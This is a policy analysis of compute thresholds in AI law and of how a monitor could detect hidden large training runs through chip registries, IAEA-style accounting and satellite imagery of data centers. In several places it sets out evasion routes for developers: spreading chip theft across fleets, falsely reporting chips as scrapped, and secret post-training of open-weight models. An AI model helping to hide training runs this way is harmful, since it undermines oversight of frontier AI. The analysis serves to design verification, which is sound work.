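The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute, and the Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold.

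The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Any developer above it must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

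New York's RAISE Act uses the same number and requires a similar report on release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version also used compute to decide which developers counted as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026).

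The US also used a threshold of 10^26 under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above that size to the government. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 with much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The table shows how many H100s would reach each threshold in 90 days at 40% utilization.

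| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | What it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3,200 | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk reduction | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 32,000 | Public reports, incident reports | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 | 32,000 | Public reports | The legislature |
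| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^26 | 32,000 | Reports to the federal government | The president |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | 320 | Ban | The treaty's own technical body |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | 3 | Monitoring | The treaty's own technical body |

The Commission has the easiest route of the three lawmakers because a delegated act doesn't require a new law. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), but only the legislature can act on the advice.

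All three laws rely on developers to report themselves, and none bans a training run because of its size. A company that hid a run of 10^26 FLOP from California would be avoiding paperwork. Under MIRI's draft, a run just over a hundredth of that size would break the treaty, so concealment is a far more serious problem there.

### How many models pass the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They started with the total compute that AI work will use. One earlier forecast had this growing 3.4-fold a year, while known training runs implied 6.3-fold. They averaged the two rates, giving the first three times the weight of the second, and got 4.1-fold a year.

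They then assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users. They divided the training compute among models based on data from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run took about 90% of the compute and models in the next factor of ten took about 9%. They assumed that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Finally, they filled each size band with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times.

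The method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI recorded 24. For the end of 2028, the median projection is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The 2024 match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kumar and Manning set the size of that year's largest run to its recorded value. Every recorded count from 2020 to 2023 also fell within their intervals, but they had drawn the method's main settings from those years.

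Epoch AI has since listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and 22 more that might exceed that threshold. The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34, so their forecast was on track in mid-2025. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

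A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's figure for the start of 2027 is 24. But the two forecasts aren't independent, since both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database leaves out many smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and classed only 156 of them as notable. The projections for 10^25 FLOP will therefore become less complete as the largest runs grow further beyond that threshold.

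### A run at the frontier

A run that stays among the largest in the world may not shrink relative to the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of it would double annually. That could not continue for long, because a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days took about 1% of the chips operating at the end of 2025, and with annual doubling the largest run would need every chip in the world by 2032.

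The compute used in the largest known training run has stopped growing at its earlier pace. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or almost exactly fivefold a year. But in September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. At the earlier pace, the record would have been close to 6 × 10^27 by then.

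Secrecy probably explains some of the gap. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of several leading 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a larger run may have gone unrecorded. Developers may also have moved compute from single large runs to experiments, later stages of training and serving users. A shortage of chips is a less likely explanation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100 equivalents. At 40% utilization, it could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, four times the compute of the Grok 4 run.

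The slowdown matters for concealment because it determines whether the largest run's share of the world's chips grows or shrinks. If the largest run had resumed fivefold annual growth at the end of 2025, starting from 5 × 10^26, it would take up about 8% of the world's chips at the end of 2028. If it stays at 5 × 10^26, its share falls to about 0.06%, shrinking as fast as that of any other fixed-size run.

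Regulators could set a threshold that rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and found that it would catch 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. To apply such a rule, regulators need a reliable figure for the largest run. If developers keep that figure secret, the threshold will be too low and catch smaller models than regulators intended.

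### A fixed capability

A regulator who worries about a particular ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, cares about the compute needed to produce that ability. This falls every year as developers find better model designs, training data and training methods, which is what algorithmic efficiency measures. If efficiency improves by a factor e each year and the stock of chips grows by a factor g, the share needed for a given capability after t years is:

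share after t years = share now / (g × e)^t

With the chip stock growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improving threefold, the share of the stock needed to train a given capability falls 7.5-fold a year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 at the end of 2028. The number of H100s needed for a 90-day run would fall from 32,000 to about 1,200, and their share of the world's chips from 0.20% to 0.0005%. Efficiency accounts for a factor of 27 in the 420-fold drop in share, and the growing stock for about 16.

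The threefold figure is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Hernandez and Brown (2020), of OpenAI, had measured slower progress in image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

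| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share falls each year by | FLOP needed at the end of 2028 | H100s for 90 days | Share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5× | 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.013% |
| 1.7-fold | 4.3× | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6,500 | 0.0026% |
| 3-fold | 7.5× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 0.0005% |
| 5.3-fold | 13× | 6.7 × 10^23 | 210 | 0.00009% |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Image recognition and text prediction have improved at different rates, and text-prediction scores miss any gains from refining a model after its initial training. The size of the run also matters. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that its advantage over older designs grows with scale. Small models had therefore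 improved much more slowly than the usual estimates imply. If that continues, the upper rows of the table are a better guide for an evader limited to a few hundred chips.

Epoch AI reports much larger yearly changes in the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance, with declines of 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the level. These prices are weak evidence of how much compute a developer needs for training, because they are for using a finished model and also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and competition among sellers.

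Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time. Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores and tests its method on models whose compute it knows. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with about 10^24. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so part of this gap may be noise. Still, a skilled evader could plausibly reach a given capability with a fraction of the compute that monitors expect, while one without the leading companies' unpublished methods would need more.

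Better training methods make a hidden site smaller because it needs fewer chips, while growth in the world's chip stock does not change its size. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a monitor who checks sites one by one would have to look for a site about a third as large as the year before.

### Compute after pre-training

Developers train a modern model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Most people mean this stage when they refer to a training run. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model is called inference.

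A FLOP count depends on which parts of this process it includes. California's law adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also include fine-tuning, along with the compute a developer uses to generate private training data. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps only the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

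The Commission excludes compute spent on failed experiments and on publicly available synthetic data from a model's legal size. It also excludes the training of the parent model in distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another, so a distilled model's legal size can be far below the compute its abilities depended on. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so using 8-bit arithmetic to save chips doesn't change the legal size of a run.

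The rules are looser for a company that modifies someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidance, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was trained with 10^26 FLOP, the company could use more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

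An evader could exploit this gap by downloading one of the many strong models with published weights and carrying out only the post-training in secret. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed post-training improvements and found that most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some were worth more than a twentyfold increase, and the one-off cost was typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training. MIRI's draft treaty addresses this gap with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which a developer could reach in 90 days with about 32 H100s.

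Inference makes the training compute count an even weaker measure of ability, because some models perform better when they use more compute on each answer. Two models with the same count may therefore have very different abilities. For the same reason, Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its benchmark scores. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report that predates the draft treaty, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used pre-training compute as a stand-in for risk but warned that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference as well.

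### Raising or lowering the threshold

A threshold kept at the same number will cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning warn that this could strain government capacity and burden a growing number of developers. They suggest lighter duties for less risky models, larger regulatory staffs or a narrower scope. California's legislators wrote in their findings that the law should follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the Commission may update the EU threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models.

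There is also a safety argument for raising the threshold. The developers of the largest models will usually be the first to reach a new dangerous capability, so a regulator who watches them gets early warning and some time to prepare defences. By this reasoning, an old capability that becomes cheap is less worrying than a new one.

The argument for lowering the threshold is that old capabilities can stay dangerous. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could produce the same ability with 10^25 FLOP by early 2028 and with 10^24 by early 2030. A threshold of 10^26 would miss both runs, and many more groups could afford them. In the findings that favor sparing smaller companies, California's legislature also concedes that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic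 risks in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

Which side is right depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from having a particular ability, and this may differ between risks. Defenders can patch software against an attack that an older model discovered, but protecting a population against a known pathogen is much harder. The AI Act doesn't quite settle the question. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that it reflects the state of the art. More efficient algorithms on their own would justify a lower threshold, but keeping up with the most advanced models would normally require a higher one.

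The two policies have opposite effects on concealment. In the table, each version of the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. The last column gives Kumar and Manning's median projections for the nearest thresholds they studied.

| Policy for the threshold | FLOP at the end of 2028 | H100s for 90 days | Share of the world's chips | Models above it |
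|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it threefold a year, with efficiency | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 0.0005% | more than 165 |
| Leave it at 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.013% | 81 |
| Raise it 2.5-fold a year, with the stock | 1.6 × 10^27 | 500,000 | 0.20% | 3 to 27 |
| Raise it fivefold a year, with the past frontier trend | 1.25 × 10^28 | 4 million | 1.6% | 3 or fewer |

Raising the threshold 2.5-fold a year keeps the smallest covered run at the same share of the world's chips and leaves regulators few models to examine. Lowering it as training becomes more efficient requires monitors to find runs 27 times smaller in a much larger stock of chips, and gives regulators more lawful models to examine.

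But a higher threshold makes monitoring easier only because it permits the runs that are hardest to detect. Monitors would be no better at finding a run of 10^26 FLOP than before, and developers would no longer have a reason to hide one. If the threshold were 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2028 and efficiency were still improving threefold a year, a developer could lawfully train a model that would have taken about 4 × 10^28 FLOP with 2025 methods. That is roughly 80 times the compute of the Grok 4 run.

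## Counting chips in a growing world stock

A threshold matters only if a monitor can find the runs that exceed it. One way to find a hidden run is to look for its chips. A developer who trains at an undeclared site has to get thousands of chips there, so a monitor with a count of the world's AI chips and a list of their holders should find some missing.

Chip accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse. The monitor takes the number of chips at the last count, adds the chips that factories have made since then, and subtracts those that owners have scrapped. Sales and shipping records show who should hold the rest. The monitor then counts the chips that owners can actually produce:

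gap = (last count + chips made − chips retired) − chips found

A gap may mean somebody has moved chips to a hidden site. It can also come from a mistyped record, a crate still at a port, or a broken server that somebody threw away without reporting.

MIRI's *Summary* of its report on verification recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, for two reasons. Many data centers don't train AI, so a list of them would include many that a monitor doesn't need. The supply chain for advanced chips also runs through very few companies, which makes it easier to secure. A monitor could register each chip at the factory, before anyone could hide it.

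To count chips after that, inspectors could visit data centers, much as American and Russian inspectors visited missile bases under the START treaties. MIRI thinks this could begin almost immediately with current technology. Alternatively, chips could report their own locations. A chip would exchange signals with several servers in known places, and the delay would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, but MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to fake the location.

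Without such a registry, Epoch AI has to infer who owns the world's chips from analysts' reports and companies' capital spending, and it does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China. A US export rule of January 2025 would have produced better data. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the rule pressed data-center operators to track their advanced chips worldwide and report on them regularly, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses AI chips until it requires sellers to identify their customers.

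### The smallest loss a count can reveal

Suppose the errors in the monitor's estimate of the gap are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. Even if no chips are missing, the estimate will almost never be exactly zero, so the monitor investigates only when the estimate exceeds an alarm level. If that level is 1.645σ, 5% of counts will set off the alarm even when nobody is cheating.

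Now suppose that somebody takes L chips. The gap will average L instead of zero, with the same scatter around it. For the gap to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, L has to be another 1.645σ above that level:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. A 1% error in the count would be 200,000 H100e, so the monitor could reliably detect only losses above about 660,000, enough for about 20 reference runs. A loss of 200,000, enough for six runs, would set off the alarm about a quarter of the time. If an evader took just the 32,000 chips needed for one run, the chance of an alarm would be 7%, compared with 5% when no chips are missing.

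To reliably detect the loss of the chips needed for one reference run, the monitor would need a standard error of about 9,700 H100e, or 0.05% of the stock. If the stock grew for another year at the latest rate of 2.6-fold, it would reach 52 million H100e, and the same standard error would be 0.02% of it.

Relaxing the standard doesn't help much. A monitor who accepted a false alarm in one count out of four would still miss many losses below 460,000 H100e. Frequent false alarms can also weaken monitoring. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point out that nuclear plant operators who face too many may start to ignore the alarms or even switch the detectors off.

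### Three ways the error can grow

Some errors in a chip count do not grow with the world stock. If a company has lost its records for 5,000 chips, the monitor will be unsure about those 5,000 however many chips factories make later. The chips sold before any registry existed are a much larger example. Their whereabouts may be uncertain, but their number cannot grow, and it falls as they wear out.

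Other mistakes, such as a clerk mistyping a serial number or a carrier delivering a server to the wrong warehouse, are independent of one another. These partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of the stock.

Errors that affect every chip in the same way don't cancel out. If factories leave 1% of their output off their reports, or owners secretly resell 1% of their chips, the error in the count doubles whenever the stock doubles.

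The table starts with a monitor who can just detect the loss of one reference run's chips from a stock of 20 million H100e. It then shows the smallest loss the same monitor could detect in later years if the stock grew 2.6-fold a year.

| Years later | World stock (H100e) | Constant error | Independent errors | Proportional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
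| 1 | 52 million | 32,000 | 52,000 | 83,000 |
| 2 | 135 million | 32,000 | 83,000 | 216,000 |
| 3 | 352 million | 32,000 | 134,000 | 562,000 |

After three years, the evader could hide one reference run, four or almost eighteen, depending on the type of error.

A real count would contain all three types. If they are unrelated to each other, they combine as

σ² = a² + b²N + c²N²

where N is the number of chips, and a, b and c are the sizes of the constant, independent and proportional errors. As N grows, the last term outgrows the others, even if c is tiny. A proportional error of 0.01% is 2,000 chips in a stock of 20 million, which hardly matters. In a stock of 352 million it is 35,000, enough on its own to hide the loss of more than three reference runs. A monitor of a fast-growing stock should therefore worry less about clerical slips than about faults that many chips share.

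### The plutonium accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept accounts of this kind for decades to check that states do not divert nuclear material from power generation to weapons. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month.

This is hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and extract the plutonium. The operator measures what enters and leaves the plant and compares the result with the stock inside. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for".

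In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the agency could not meet its goal at large plants. His main example was Rokkasho, a plant Japan was planning for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005) sets out the calculation, which uses the same factor of 3.3, in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* With a 1% measurement error and one inventory a year, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. A post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2023) gives a lower figure for the plant's planned output, 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, which would reduce the detectable loss to about 217 kg, still 27 times the agency's goal.

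The problem grew with the size of the plants. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, describe an earlier plant at Karlsruhe, Germany, that produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. With a 1% error, the smallest detectable loss would have been about 10 kg, close to the goal. Lyman notes that the agency's expected error for reprocessing plants was 1% in both 1990 and 2001. Because the error is proportional to the amount of plutonium processed, a percentage that was nearly good enough for a small plant was far too large for Rokkasho.

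The agency first responded by relaxing the standard to what its instruments could detect. It also came to rely more on containment and surveillance, chiefly seals and cameras, to show that nobody had opened a tank or moved fuel between counts. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts met to discuss how to safeguard a plant as large as Rokkasho. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the experts recommended using seals and cameras wherever possible, monitoring the process automatically, and doing the accounting more often.

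Kuperman and colleagues accept that seals and cameras are useful, but they object that nobody can cover all of a reprocessing plant's pipes, valves, pumps and tanks, and they want better accounting as well. Lyman wrote in 2005 that he had seen no report claiming that the system at Rokkasho could meet the agency's goals. The agency's defence is partly reasonable, since a thief has to get past the cameras as well as the accounts, but it replaces a measurable standard with a judgment about how likely the cameras are to catch somebody.

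More frequent inventories would reduce the error, because less plutonium passes through the plant between counts. The smallest detectable loss would fall from 246 kg with yearly inventories to about 5 kg with weekly ones. Miller showed that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kg, but a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, leaving operators no time to run it. They can estimate the stock while the plant is running, but less accurately.

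An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, showed that accounting can be useful but slow. A broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the loss went unnoticed for eight months, although the operator had earlier described the plant's frequent accounting as "fully operational". Several safety instruments were faulty, and the accounting staff gave the first warning.

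### Why chips are easier to count

The IAEA's 1% error comes from measuring a liquid. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary separates material "in item form", meaning units that inspectors can identify one by one, from material "in bulk form", such as liquid, gas or powder. Data-center chips are items, and a registry could give each one a serial number. Inspectors would count the chips, so the total wouldn't be off because of instrument error.

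Chips also don't get stuck in processing equipment, as plutonium can. By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a Japanese fuel plant in Tokaimura because powder had collected in the equipment. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment to reduce the figure to less than 10 kg.

With serial numbers, the monitor can also identify which chips are missing. A surplus at one data center cannot cancel a shortage elsewhere because the serial numbers won't match, whereas in a plutonium account, a measurement that is too high in one tank can conceal a loss from another. With a complete registry and honest inspectors, the error from counting alone could be far below 0.05%.

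But chips also go missing for innocent reasons, and the monitor has to know how often. Suppose 0.5% of 20 million chips, or 100,000, are missing because of breakages and poor records. If the monitor knows this rate exactly and the losses are independent, chance will change the number by only about 300 between counts, and the loss of a reference run's 32,000 chips will be obvious. But if the estimate of the rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, or 20,000 chips, the monitor can reliably detect only losses above about 66,000. To detect the reference run, the monitor would have to know the rate to within 0.05 points now and 0.02 points a year later.

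The growth of the stock makes this harder in two more ways. First, more chips are in transit to data centers at any time. If 1% of the 4.5 million H100e shipped in the last quarter of 2025 went missing, that would be 45,000 H100e, more than enough for one reference run. Second, the large sales of recent years will lead to many retirements. Most of the 5.3 million H100e sold in 2024 will probably reach the end of their working lives between 2027 and 2030. If owners falsely reported 1% of these as scrapped and sent them to a hidden site, they would have enough for a reference run and a half. A registry would need someone to check that chips reported as scrapped no longer work.

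The monitor could also balance each company's account separately. It could detect the loss of 32,000 H100e from a fleet of 500,000 if its error were 1.9% or less. An evader could respond by taking a few hundred chips from each of a hundred fleets. Each loss would be too small to notice, and the monitor would again have to add up all the accounts and their errors.

None of this applies to a chip that never enters the registry. A country could run an undeclared production line, or a factory could report less than it makes. China's own chips are the obvious concern. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. At 4%, Huawei would make 40,000 H100e for every million that Nvidia makes, enough for a reference run. Without China's cooperation, a registry would have to rely on outside estimates of Huawei's production.

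### Smuggled chips and today's error

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied some of the chips that Chinese buyers could not get legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of China's AI compute. (It matches the smallest detectable loss in the earlier example only by coincidence.)

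Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts with chips that allegedly left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe cases totaling about 282,000 H100e. In the largest, which accounts for 141,000, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations, chips that may never have reached China, and undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of the smuggling has come to light, with a range of 10% to 80%. This approach gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

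The other approach starts from sales inside China. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers of banned chips in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year (about 200 to 12,000) and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the two estimates. Its weakest assumption is the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smugglers may be better or worse at avoiding notice. Averaging also made the final interval narrower than either original interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent, and some of the same cases appear in both.

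Other estimates are similar, though they share some of the same evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI and a ChinaTalk analyst both used part of the CNAS model, and the analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025.

Two further cases show that comparing records can reveal a gap without showing where any particular chip is now. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 might have gone to China, though nobody has proved this in court, or they might have been waiting for installation or missing from Nvidia's list. In the trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded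 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the difference would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e if all of it was AI hardware.

The width of Epoch AI's 90% interval gives a rough idea of today's accounting error. The interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, or about 40 reference runs. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.3 standard errors wide, which implies a standard error of around 400,000 H100e, or 2% of the world stock. This conversion is only approximate because the distribution is lopsided. The smallest reliably detectable loss is also 3.3 standard errors, so a monitor would need an error 40 times smaller to detect a single reference run. The interval covers only smuggling into China, and uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia and others have sold adds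 to the error.

An evader would still have to collect the smuggled chips in one place. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and a reference run would take more than a hundred such orders. But one scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro diversion could supply enough chips for four runs.

CNAS (2023) expected that more controlled chips would mean more opportunities for diversion, and Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 159,000 H100e in 2024 (3.0% of worldwide sales) and 480,000 in 2025 (3.4%). If smuggling stayed at 3% of sales, it would exceed a million H100e in 2026, and the error in any count would probably grow in proportion to the stock.

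Two years of uncertain estimates are not enough to establish such a pattern. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter US controls in 2025, which made smuggling more profitable, and says recent arrests may have since reduced it. Smuggling also depends on how many chips Chinese buyers want and cannot get legally, and that number does not necessarily change with the size of the world stock.

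## Finding an undeclared data center

A developer who hid 32,000 chips from chip accounting would still need a building, a power supply and a cooling system to run them. Satellites can observe parts of all three, so a monitor can search for the site without knowing how many chips are missing.

### What an outside observer can see

Epoch AI uses three features to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. Counting the fans requires images with pixels 30 cm wide or smaller. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 m wide, can show land clearing and new buildings.

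Satellite and aerial images can contradict what owners say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from the same month showed unfinished foundations. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35. The company removed the extra turbines after residents complained.

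Permits and purchases provide details that the images don't show. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators, the site's address and its owner. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* counted ten gas turbines at a site in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe was building for OpenAI. Crusoe had a contract for a turbine model that produces 36.8 MW, so the ten would supply 368 MW.

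Chip orders can reveal a site before it is finished. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. According to the report, DeepSeek would use the chips to serve users and had no current plans to train models on them, which satellite images could not confirm.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat. The Federation of American Scientists proposes future research into detecting that heat with thermal cameras, though other heavy industry gives off heat too. One such camera is on HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 metres across.

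### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually starts its search with a tip from the news, a company announcement or a social media post. When the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, its analysts looked through images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana.

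They then estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. From the specifications of hundreds of products, they worked out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power used by the servers and their supporting equipment. The analysts multiply it by 1.2 for a hyperscaler, or 1.4 for other owners, to get the power of the whole facility. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

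Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It adjusted its cooling formulas to fit some of the same sites it used to check them, so the error could be larger at an unfamiliar site.

In the last step, the analysts divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. Unless the owner has disclosed the chip type, they infer it from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. For a hidden site, this guess would probably cause a larger error than the cooling formulas. A site with 40 MW of IT power could have about 33,000 H100e if it used H100s, about 57,000 if it used Nvidia's newer B200s, and about 19,000 if it used Huawei chips like those at the Horinger campus described below.

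At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts also mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, roughly the scale of the reference run. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

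### The power of the reference run

An H100 draws up to 700 W, so 32,000 of them draw up to 22 MW. Doubling this to cover the other server hardware, the network and the cooling gives about 45 MW. This is slightly low compared with the 47 to 55 MW that Epoch AI's factors give. Two cooling towers of the kind at Omaha could remove most of the heat.

The same run needs about 13,000 B200s, which draw about 1,000 W each, for a total of 26 MW by the same doubling rule. A developer's other choices affect power use even more. The slow, efficient version of the run needs only 5,400 H100s and would use less than 8 MW.

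Epoch AI's estimates for real sites show a similar range. The last column of the table gives each site's IT power scaled down to 32,000 H100e.

| Site | Estimated compute (H100e) | IT power | IT power for 32,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 63 MW |
| Amazon New Carlisle, 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 41 MW |
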